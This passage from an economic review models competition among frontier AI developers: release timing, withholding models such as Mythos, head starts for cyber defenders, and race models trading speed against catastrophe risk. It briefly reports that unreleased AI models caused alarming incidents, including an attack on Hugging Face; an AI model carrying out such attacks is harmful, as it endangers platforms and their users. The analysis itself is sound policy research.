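Zhang, Zhang and Xu model two equally capable developers that release one version after another, whereas Fudenberg and Tirole's firms adopt once and Qi's firms release once. Each month the research frontier advances, and each developer either pays a fixed cost to release a version that matches it or lets its current version age. The paper uses the demand estimates from the marketplace to calculate each developer's share of customers, which depends on how old its version is compared with its rival's.

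These estimates imply that a developer whose version is one month newer than its rival's wins 56 percent of their combined customers, and one whose version is two months newer wins 62 percent. The developer that released most recently, rather than the one that released first, therefore has the larger share until its rival's next release.

Developers have a reason to take turns being ahead. Suppose three leading developers each have 27 percent of the market when they are level. One that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead of the others has 46 percent, and one that falls equally far behind has 14 percent. A developer that spent half its time ahead and half behind would therefore average 30 percent, more than the 27 percent it would get by always staying level. In the two-firm game, the developers never release in the same month.

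| Release cost, % of annual market revenue | Releases per developer per year | Changes of lead per year | Typical gap after rival's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 6 | 12 | 1 month |
| **0.6 to 0.8** | 4 | 8 | 2 months |
| **4** | 1.5 | 3 | 6 months |
| **6** | 1.2 | 2.4 | 5 months |

Between 1 and 3 percent, the model has no stable pattern because each developer keeps changing its plan in response to the other's. The low-cost rows fit the leading developers best because those developers release four to six times a year.

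Rivalry makes releases more frequent in this game. If the two developers coordinated to maximise their joint profit, they would each release three or four times a year at the low costs, instead of four to six. They would save the cost of releases that mainly take customers from each other.

In practice, the lead changes less often than in the game. Anthropic had the most revenue on the marketplace in 106 of the 116 weeks up to May 2026, and the leader changed only 11 times. The game assumes that the two developers are identical, so neither can usually lead. The lead in the game is also in capability, not revenue, and a company with loyal customers can keep the lead in revenue while a rival's model is briefly better.

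### How closely releases cluster

Four leading developers released models within 12 days in November 2025. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.1 on the 12th, followed by xAI's Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Qi's paper gives these dates but describes the four releases as falling within six days.

A single cluster of releases is weak evidence that developers time them strategically. If four developers each released five models a year at random times, all four would release within the same 12 days about once a decade. Such a cluster would be more likely if the four could come from a larger group. According to Qi, 12 developers had trained models above a compute threshold that regulators use to identify the most powerful models by mid-2025.

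Releases cluster in the marketplace data. Zhang, Zhang and Xu report that an average of 0.54 versions in the top quarter for capability arrived each week, but only 24 percent of weeks had any. Those weeks averaged more than two versions each. If versions had arrived independently at the same average rate, about 42 percent of weeks would have had at least one. Part of this clustering must come from developers that release several versions together, such as a large model and a small one, which has nothing to do with rivals.

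Timing relative to rivals is a more direct measure. Anthropic's typical frontier release came one week after a rival's, whereas the release game predicts a gap of one to two months at low release costs. The difference arises partly because the game moves in monthly steps, which makes its shortest gap between two releases a month, and partly because it has only two developers. Anthropic's rivals together released 22 frontier versions over the period, about one every five weeks. If Anthropic had chosen its dates at random, its typical release would have come three to four weeks after the most recent rival release.

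Additional rivals therefore explain much of the difference, but not all of it. The rest could be luck, because the one-week figure is the median of only eight Anthropic releases. It could also be a deliberate response. Customers switch gradually, with only about a third of the eventual change happening in the first three weeks, so a developer that replies within a week can reach most of its customers before they leave. The release game omits this effect because it assumes that customers switch immediately.

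A developer can respond that fast only if its model is nearly ready when the rival releases. To do this, it might hold back a finished model or shorten the final testing. Developers may also finish at similar times without watching each other, for example because they received the same new chips or adopted the same research ideas. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing not only the release dates but also when each model was ready and whether its developer changed the date after a rival's announcement.

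## How release funds research, and when a model is kept internal

A developer's release date affects how much it can spend on research, which in turn affects what it can release later. A release brings in revenue, data on how people use the model, and sales figures that may persuade investors to put in more money. But serving customers takes up chips the developer could use for research, and rivals can study the model. The release date that earns the most from one product may therefore not be the best one for the company as a whole.

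### When early revenue is worth more than a better product

Suppose Alder has a model that would earn $5 billion if released now, or $8 billion in today's money if released after another year of improvement. Only the revenue from releasing now would arrive in time for the next research budget. As in the earlier example of a single firm, a research budget of *C* billion dollars brings gains worth 8√*C* billion dollars, so Alder would ideally spend $16 billion.

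If Alder looked only at this product, it would wait. But suppose it can't raise outside money, so its research budget is limited to its cash reserves plus what the model has already earned. With reserves of $4 billion, Alder can spend $4 billion on research if it waits and $9 billion if it releases now. Waiting gives it research gains of $16 billion plus $8 billion from the product. Releasing now gives it research gains of $24 billion. The totals are equal, so the better choice switches when reserves are $4 billion.

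| Cash reserves ($ billion) | Total if Alder releases now | Total if Alder waits |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 19.6 | 16 |
| **4** | 24 | 24 |
| **9** | 29.9 | 32 |
| **16** | 37 | 40 |

At the switching point, an extra $5 billion of research adds $8 billion of gains, so each dollar of early revenue is worth $1.60. A richer company gains less from early revenue because its research has already reached diminishing returns. With reserves of $16 billion, Alder can afford its ideal budget without early revenue, so it should choose the release date that earns the most from the product.

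Access to outside money has a similar effect. If Alder can raise any amount at an extra cost of 20 percent, $5 billion of early revenue saves it at most $6 billion, so it should wait however small its reserves are. Releasing early makes sense only if the extra cost is above 60 percent. Copying also favours waiting. If an early release helps Birch catch up and so lowers Alder's research gains by 10 percent, the switching point drops from $4 billion of reserves to about $1.8 billion.

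Anthropic has more than $130 billion on hand, so it doesn't need to rush out a model to pay next year's researchers. According to Mowshowitz, it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But its compute commitments are several times its cash, so it needs future releases to sell well. Mowshowitz links its slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. For a company in this position, a disappointing release probably threatens research more than a late one does.

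### Selling this year to do more research next year

In the short run a developer has a fixed number of chips, so serving customers slows its research, but the revenue can buy more chips later. Suppose Alder has 100 units of compute this year and will have 100 units for research next year whatever it does. Each unit that serves customers this year earns enough to buy two more units for next year. Each year's research progress is the square root of the compute Alder uses for research.

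If Alder serves no customers, its progress over the two years is 10 + 10 = 20. If it uses half of this year's compute to serve customers, its progress is √50 + √200, or about 21.2. No other split gives more progress, so even a company that cared only about research would sell access to its models. More generally, if each unit that serves customers pays for *m* units next year, the best share of this year's compute to use for customers is 1 − 1/*m*. That is 75 percent if *m* is 4, and zero if *m* is 1.

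Now suppose there is a good chance that Birch will win the race within a year, so Alder values next year's progress only half as much as this year's. If *m* is 2, Alder should then serve nobody and put all its chips into research. A company that expects the race to last will behave much more like an ordinary business, using its chips to serve customers, than one that expects it to end soon.

### Who should give up compute for safety

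Gan asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. The reference split is 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. In the model, a regulator tries to minimise the chance of losing control of AI while limiting how much service customers lose. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming top experts.

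Taking the compute from customers gives them less service but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research delays each new model, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before it arrives but also prolongs the danger from existing models. Customers also wait longer for the end of the period, when capability research stops and its chips become free for other uses.

In the model, halving research's share of the company's compute from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the research by only 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if the company's compute weren't growing, but compute doubles every six months, so a company that slows its research does more of it later, when it has more compute.

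Suppose the regulator allows customers to lose 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would have received over the 18 months. If customers give up all the extra compute at a constant rate, the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and the customers' share drops from 45 to 35.2 percent. From there, moving one more percentage point to safety reduces the hazard 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. But it may also cost customers more, depending on how many of the freed chips they can use at the end:

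| Customers' share of compute after the period | Hazard reduction per unit of lost service, taking compute from customers | The same, taking it from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| **45%** | 0.084 | 0.111 |

If customers can use all the freed chips, they lose a lot from a late finish, so the compute should come from their share now. It should come from capability research if customers can't use any of the freed chips. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the period.

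The answer also depends on what share of the company's compute goes to capability research at the start. If it is more than 64 percent, the company should take some away however many chips customers could use later, because losing each percentage point causes less delay when the share is larger. Anthropic seems to be in this range, since its accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users, internal use and safety work, and the equivalent for 2025 was 62 percent. The accounts are therefore some evidence for taking compute from capability research, but they are not decisive.

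Another uncertainty is how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of its amount. If it rises with the fourth root instead, customers feel any cut more sharply, and the company should take compute from capability research in both cases in the table. If it rises with the three-quarters power, the company should take compute from customers in both cases.

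Gan also finds that safety research should get most of its extra compute early. In the best plan that takes no compute from capability research, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point on the capability scale. Cutting the compute used to serve customers affects them less early on because the models are still relatively weak, and what researchers learn early makes every later stage safer.

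The model takes the company's total compute as given and measures customers' losses in units of service, not revenue. But a company that depends on sales would have less money for chips later if it took compute away from customers. It therefore has another reason to take compute for safety from capability research instead, although slower research would eventually hurt sales too.

### When secrecy pays

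A developer can also finish a model and not sell it. Its staff can use the model for research either way, but keeping it internal frees the chips that customers would have used and keeps the model away from rivals and criminals. If a developer with Gan's reference split moved all its customers' compute to capability research, the share for that research would rise from 50 to 95 percent. With square-root returns, the developer would progress 38 percent faster.

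Few companies could afford to stop serving customers, so a developer is more likely to keep its best model internal and continue selling an older one. But a typical frontier model on OpenRouter loses half its market share in about three months. Sales of an older model might therefore fund a company for some months, but probably not for years.

Suppose Alder's new model would earn $10 billion after the cost of serving customers. Releasing it would also reduce Alder's chance of winning the race to AGI by eight percentage points, five because Birch would copy the model and three because Alder would have to take chips from research. If the prize for winning is $100 billion, releasing the model costs Alder $8 billion on average, so Alder should release it. If the prize is $150 billion, releasing costs $12 billion, so Alder should keep the model internal. Alder breaks even at a prize of $125 billion,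 or at $100 billion if it also expects to pay $2 billion in compensation for misuse.

Competition for customers pushes a developer to release sooner, but a developer competing for a much larger prize has a reason to hold back if a release would help its rivals win it.

Secrecy also reduces outside scrutiny. Customers and independent researchers find faults that a company's own staff miss, but they can't test a model they can't access. Internal use is also risky. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills's article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most alarming incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

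### What withholding Mythos cost Anthropic

Anthropic's handling of Mythos in 2026 is the best-known case of a developer holding back a finished model. The company announced the model but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. In an October reply to a critic, Amodei said that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it shared them only with selected cyber defence partners. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*).

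Amodei's date applies to the whole class of models, and access to Mythos itself seems to have widened more gradually. On 26 June, Albergotti and Smith reported that the US had released the model to some American companies (*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). OpenAI gave a new model a limited release the same day.

Amodei didn't put a dollar figure on the delay, but the OpenRouter data allow a rough estimate of its effect on market share. At a continuous rate of decline of 2.8 a year, a typical frontier model held back for four months starts with about 40 percent of the market share it could have had. Anthropic's loss was probably smaller, because that rate includes customers who move to the same developer's newer models. But competitors were catching up. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software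 flaws. The four-month delay took up about half the time before that happened.

Amodei was defending the company when he described the delay as a sacrifice, and withholding a model may also have commercial benefits, since it can advertise how powerful the model is. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* describes researchers who were wary of a pattern in which Anthropic declined to release Mythos and later, just days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, called for a way to pause AI development. I think the delay still lost Anthropic money overall, since publicity brings in less than customers do, but the company could use the model for its own research in the meantime.

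### A head start for defenders

Limited release is a compromise between selling a model to everyone and keeping it internal. *The Oracle's Gambit* models it as a game between a developer, an attacker and a defender who fixes software. The developer first decides how many weeks to give the new model to the defender alone. The defender and attacker then race to fix or exploit the same vulnerabilities.

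The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is released. Each side attempts one step per week, and a better model makes success more likely. A step with a 25 percent chance of success each week takes four weeks on average.

The model's estimated success rates give the following average times for a single vulnerability. They leave out attackers who work backwards from a patch.

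| Who has which model | Weeks until attacker has an exploit | Weeks until defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| **Both have Claude Opus 4.6** | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| **Both have Mythos Preview** | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| **Only the defender has Mythos Preview** | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides speeds up the defender by three weeks but the attacker by more than four. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead on average. But users take another nine weeks to install the patch everywhere, so the head start has to be fairly long.

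In the full game, with two vulnerabilities, the developer's best choice is to give defenders a 24-week head start, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than a public release would. With one vulnerability, the best head start is 12 weeks. Keeping the model from both attackers and defenders is worse than a limited release, because defenders don't get the better tool.

The length of the head start rests on weak evidence. GPT-5.1 estimated the success rates from benchmark results while playing five different security experts, so agreement among the five means less than agreement among five people would. The nine weeks for installing a patch come from a single industry average. The developer's cost for each week of delay is an assumed 5 percent of the weekly damage from one completely unpatched vulnerability.

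The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 24 weeks. When the researchers varied the success rates within the range of the simulated experts' estimates, a limited release was best in 80 to 95 percent of cases, depending on which models they compared. There is also some practical evidence from Mozilla, which used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

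Anthropic's partners had Mythos for two or three months before the general release that Amodei describes, about half the optimal period in the game. The actual period could be shorter because the developer in the game counts all the damage to defenders as its own loss, whereas a real company bears only part of it. The game also leaves out rival developers, and in reality attackers might get a similar model from one of them.

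### Models that stay inside

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both debating whether to release their strongest models at all. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some employees wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are unnamed, but there is public evidence of a gap between internal and released models, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

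A company that keeps its best model internal can still earn some revenue. Some of the people Mills describes suggest offering access through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics, while the most capable models stay inside the company. If Alder could earn $4 billion this way without helping Birch or using many chips, secrecy would cost it only $6 billion in lost sales instead of $10 billion. It would then keep the model internal for any prize above $75 billion, down from $125 billion.

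The more a company can earn from a model without releasing it, the less a delay in release slows its research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore proposes limiting internal use as well. The limit, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), would bar a developer for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

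A 14-day wait for a new model delays research by less than 14 days, because the staff keep working with the older one. The delay is about three days if the new model would make research 30 percent faster, and a week if it would double the speed. The same wait therefore delays research more as AI takes over more of the work.

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that if Anthropic's wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

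Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first major stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), calls the delay very substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's group estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. Anthropic could therefore lose much of its lead over its rivals without slowing the technology much.

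## Dividing a budget between speed and safety when a disaster would hit everyone

A developer that moves resources from speed to safety makes a disaster less likely for everyone, but it alone becomes less likely to win the race. Competing developers therefore tend to be less careful than they would all like to be. Most economic models of this trade-off predict this, but they differ on whether each extra competitor makes the problem worse.

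### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so it doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0 and thinks losing is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Cutting safety can raise a team's score by at most 1, so if μ is 10, most weaker teams can't catch up that way.

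Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But its own AI is now more dangerous. That matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

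*s* = μ / (*en*).

Teams choose this level if μ is less than *en* and full safety otherwise. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. If μ and *e* are both 1, going from two teams to five lowers the safety level they choose from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader wins, but its lead over the second team limits how careful it can be. If the leader has a lead of 0.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing a level just below 0.1. With an enmity *e* of 1, it prefers that to losing. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above 0.4, or more generally above its lead divided by *e*. The average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), so extra teams leave the leader less room for safety.

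In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks. Each cell of the table shows the chance of disaster when *e* is 1, first for two teams and then for five.

| What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 4 | μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 50%, 80% | 0%, 20% | 0%, 0% |
| **Only its own** | 67%, 83% | 8%, 33% | 1.3%, 0.5% |
| **Everyone's** | 67%, 83% | 23%, 45% | 10%, 22% |

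Knowing about capabilities makes disaster more likely because a team cuts safety when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, but knowing everyone's capability can be either safer or more dangerous than knowing only one's own. With two teams, and with μ and *e* both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they know everyone's.

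Adding teams usually also raises the risk, but not when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is unlikely to be weak.

Real developers can test each other's released models but can't see unreleased ones, so they know roughly where they stand. They are closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. But the theoretical model leaves out money and assumes that the only drawback of safety work is that a team may fall behind in the race.

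### Splitting one pool of resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that constraint by having speed and safety draw on the same scarce resources. When the same total is divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI arrives sooner and with a higher conditional risk, meaning the chance that AGI ends in "doom" once someone reaches it.

An example with invented numbers produces the same pattern. Suppose the first developer to reach AGI earns $100 billion if the AGI is safe, while doom costs every developer $50 billion, whoever caused it. The chance of doom equals the share of its resources that the winner put into speed. The discount rate is 10 percent a year. If all developers put everything into speed, AGI would take five years on average.

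Let *R* be the yearly rate at which one developer would reach AGI if it put everything into speed. With *n* developers sharing the pool, *R* is 0.2/*n*. If Alder devotes a share *x* to speed and each of its rivals devotes a share *y*, Alder's expected profit in billions of dollars is

*V* = *R* × [*x*(100 − 150*x*) − 50(*n* − 1)*y*²] / (0.1 + *R*(*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*)).

The first term in the square brackets is what Alder expects from its own wins, and the second is the harm it expects from its rivals' wins. As in the basic race, the denominator is everyone's speed plus the discount rate. The table shows the equilibrium, where every developer chooses the same share.

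| Developers | Speed share, and chance of doom | The same with ten times the resources | Value of AGI's arrival to each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 26% | 14% | $60 billion |
| **2** | 31% | 27% | $19 billion |
| **4** | 33% | 33% | $0 |
| **8** | 35% | 36% | −$9 billion |

A single developer takes some risk because it wants the prize soon, and two developers take more because each also wants to stop the other from winning. The last column uses the original resources and gives each developer's average payoff when AGI arrives, before anyone knows who will win.

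Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this payoff is negative when the number of developers exceeds a critical level, which is four in the example. With eight developers, each has an 8 percent chance of winning safely, which is worth $8 billion on average, and a 35 percent chance of doom, which costs it $17 billion on average.

All eight companies would be better off if nobody ever reached AGI, but each keeps racing because the other seven would still expose it to disaster if it dropped out. When AGI arrives, the winner can expect $48 billion on average, while each loser can expect to lose $17 billion. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote the paper, told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could help explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while pushing ahead, although a company that expected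 to benefit from AGI might give the same warnings.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers conditional risk when the number of firms is below the critical size, but raises that risk when the number is above it. In the example, this happens because the extra resources make the date of AGI less sensitive to any one developer's choices.

With two developers, AGI is worth having, so both skimp on safety partly to get it sooner. If they have ten times the resources, AGI will come soon anyway, so they can be more careful. With eight developers, AGI is bad for them on average, so each holds back a little to postpone it. If these eight have ten times the resources, one developer's restraint delays AGI very little, so each competes harder to win.

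More resources can lower the risk once AGI arrives but raise the risk in the near future. When two developers have ten times the resources, the chance of doom once AGI arrives falls from 31 to 27 percent. But AGI then arrives in about two years on average instead of 16, and the chance of doom within five years rises from 8 to 25 percent.

### What each month of delay is worth

Gan tracks the danger month by month. Three identical developers each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The model covers the same period as Gan's model of compute for safety, ending when AI outperforms top experts. A catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out the value of all three.

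Most of the important numbers are scenario inputs, not estimates. Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, development at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Full speed again means a research share of 50 percent, and Gan assumes the danger is over once the period ends.

As before, research has square-root returns and compute doubles every six months. Better models also make research ten times as productive by the end of the period. If *x* is the percentage of compute that goes to capability research, the period lasts *T* months, where

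2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*).

*T* is 18 months when developers spend 50 percent of their compute on research, and only 69 months when they spend 0.06 percent. Compute grows almost 3,000-fold over 69 months, so by then 0.06 percent of it is more than three times the research compute that racing developers start with.

Using a model of a given capability adds hazard every month, and training a more capable one adds hazard with every step up in capability. At full speed, use and training each contribute half of the cumulative hazard of 1.39. Three quarters of that hazard comes in the second half of the capability scale, which developers cross in the last three months.

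Safety knowledge reduces both hazards. When 5 percent of the budget goes to safety, a year of research cuts the hazard at every later capability level by 64 percent. This learning doesn't depend on how fast capability advances, so a delay allows more of it but also prolongs exposure to existing models.

Gan defines the value of a month as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard. At a research share of 50 percent, the extra knowledge removes almost 0.11 and the extra exposure adds almost 0.03, for a net reduction of 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent a month. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. The value shrinks as development slows, because by then safety knowledge has removed most of the danger.

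### Three reasons not to wait

Whether developers accept another month of delay depends on how much it costs them. Suppose the prize is worth $300 billion and each developer also has a business worth $100 billion if it survives. If they have equal chances of winning, each expects $200 billion. These proportions match Gan's baseline.

A month's delay costs a developer 0.25 percent of its expected payoff through discounting. The developer also gives up a month's advantage over its rivals, which lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. That loss is worth $5 billion, or 2.5 percent of the expected payoff, which brings the total cost to 2.75 percent.

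The developer also creates only a third of the industry's danger, so slowing down alone removes only a third of the danger that a delay by everyone would remove. It therefore waits only if a month is worth at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this threshold, harm to others that the developer doesn't count adds 0.5, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5.

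Under a common rule, all three developers slow down together, so they get the full reduction in danger and none falls behind the others. They should keep slowing down until another month of delay reduces the danger by only 0.25 percent.

| | Lowest acceptable value of a month | Research share | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
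| **Contest, with all harm counted** | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **No contest, with harm to others uncounted** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Under the common rule in the last row, developers almost halt capability research at first. If they could agree to a delay of no more than 12 months, the best common share would be 7.7 percent. The period would then last 30 months, with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

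Racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 75 percent, 69 percentage points higher than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers it to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of that gap. If developers first start counting all the harm from their own research, the chance drops to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

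The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as much safety to justify what it loses by waiting, so the contest's 2.5 percent becomes 7.5 percent.

### How far to trust the contest's share

Gan infers how much the market rewards an early arrival instead of measuring it. Gan assumes a research share of 50 percent, works out how much of it discounting and uncounted harm can explain, and attributes the rest to the contest. This inference holds only if developers believe racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they thought the danger was small, a smaller advantage would be enough to make them race just as fast.

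If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if Gan removes it second, an average of 44 percent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and uncounted harm would push developers beyond a 50 percent research share even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5 to 10 percent, although the chance should be higher in a full-speed race than under ordinary conditions.

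Sales revenue has the opposite effect on the calculation. The model leaves it out of the developers' payoffs, so only the fear of catastrophe stops them from taking all the compute that serves customers. Real developers also hold back because they need the revenue, and the contest would have to be stronger than Gan's figure to outweigh that need. The model gives good reason to think that a contest can greatly speed up development, but it doesn't establish how much of today's speed comes from one.

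The fit also breaks down if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months. The same 75 percent chance of catastrophe is then spread over fewer months, so each extra month is more dangerous. With a nine-month period, the value of a month peaks at a research share of 16 percent. A developer whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible, so no strength of contest makes 50 percent an equilibrium. If Gan instead keeps the contest at its baseline strength, developers put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, everything except the safety share.

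The fit works for a full-speed period of 36 months and gives similar results. The common rule lengthens the period to 84 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

Extra safety research reduces risk less when developers respond by speeding up. If every developer must devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, racing developers raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4.1 percent. Developers also speed up when safety methods improve. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would drop to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but only to 66 percent after developers sped up.

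### Whether more competitors raise the danger

In Gan's model, two developers each put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. With three developers, each puts in 50 percent and the chance rises to 75 percent. With four, each puts in 95 percent, the most it can, and the chance reaches 81 percent. Developers put more into capability when they have more rivals because each accounts for a smaller part of the danger and has more competitors to take the prize from.

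These figures rest on the assumption that, at a given speed, the industry's total danger is the same however many developers there are. Gan also tries assuming that each developer adds the same danger no matter how many others there are. The incentive to race is then strongest with three developers and slightly weaker with four. Total risk still rises with each added developer, at least up to five, because each one is another possible source of catastrophe.

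A year before co-writing the model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, Polborn reached the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In this paper, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a disaster that hits everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the least careful developer. A more careful developer lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all developers end up equally careless.

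A lone developer would have no reason to take any risk. Two developers take the most risk, and additional rivals make the best equilibrium safer, as long as a developer values the prize no more than it fears the disaster. With many rivals, loosening safety slightly is less likely to decide who wins, but each developer still suffers the full disaster. Polborn's result applies only to the best equilibrium. There is always another in which every developer is as careless as possible, because none can reduce the risk alone.

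In one of Polborn's examples, the disaster is ten times as bad as the prize is good, and loosening restrictions by 1 percent raises a developer's odds against an equal rival by about 35 percent. Two developers accept a 42 percent chance of disaster. Polborn's formula gives only 21 percent for ten developers, but it covers only tiny changes in restrictions. If one of the ten loosened its restrictions by 10 percent, its chance of winning would rise from 10 to 66 percent, while the chance of disaster would rise only from 21 to 23 percent. The developer would gain from doing this, so 21 percent isn't an equilibrium. The lowest risk at which no developer gains from a larger change is about 34 percent, so the risk is still lower with ten developers than with two, but by much less than the formula implies.

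The models give different results largely because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a developer suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which becomes less likely with each new rival, while Polborn assumes that it suffers whether it wins or loses. Polborn's assumption fits the industry better on this point, because several developers have powerful AI models at the same time and any of them could cause a disaster.

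But Polborn also assumes that equally careful developers either all cause a disaster or all avoid it, so an extra one adds no danger of its own. Accidents also depend on each company's staff, security and luck. If ten developers each had an independent 3 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one did so would be 26 percent. With two developers half as careful, at 6 percent each, it would be 12 percent. More competitors are therefore likely to raise the total danger unless they become much more careful or their risks overlap almost completely.

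Where a new competitor gets its resources also matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed, which is reasonable while chips are scarce and a new developer has to outbid the existing ones. Gan assumes each newcomer brings its own compute, which is more reasonable over several years, as chipmakers expand.

A developer can sometimes be more cautious when it has a rival, because it can wait and learn from the rival's deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between deploying a possibly unsafe technology now and testing it for another period. If one firm deploys, both find out whether its technology is safe. When the two technologies are similar and testing is unreliable, each firm would like the other to go first, and they may deploy less than would maximise their joint profit. When testing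 is reliable, each firm has less to learn from its rival, and a large enough first-mover advantage can make both deploy too early.

Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology and prevent further harm. But waiting to learn from a rival's mistake doesn't help a firm if that mistake destroys them both.

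## When firms deploy despite a shared danger and when they hold back

A developer can usually avoid the risks of a new technology by waiting, but not if a rival's disaster would destroy the developer too. Some economic models predict that both companies will then deploy, however bad the disaster would be. In others, the shared danger gives both a reason to hold back.

### How a shared loss cancels out

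*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, has two developers that could each deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. AGI is worth *V*, deploying it costs *I*, and it is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each developer loses *D*, whichever of them deployed it. When the winner takes the whole market, the expected payoffs are

Leader: *L* = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

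Follower: *F* = −(1 − π)*D*

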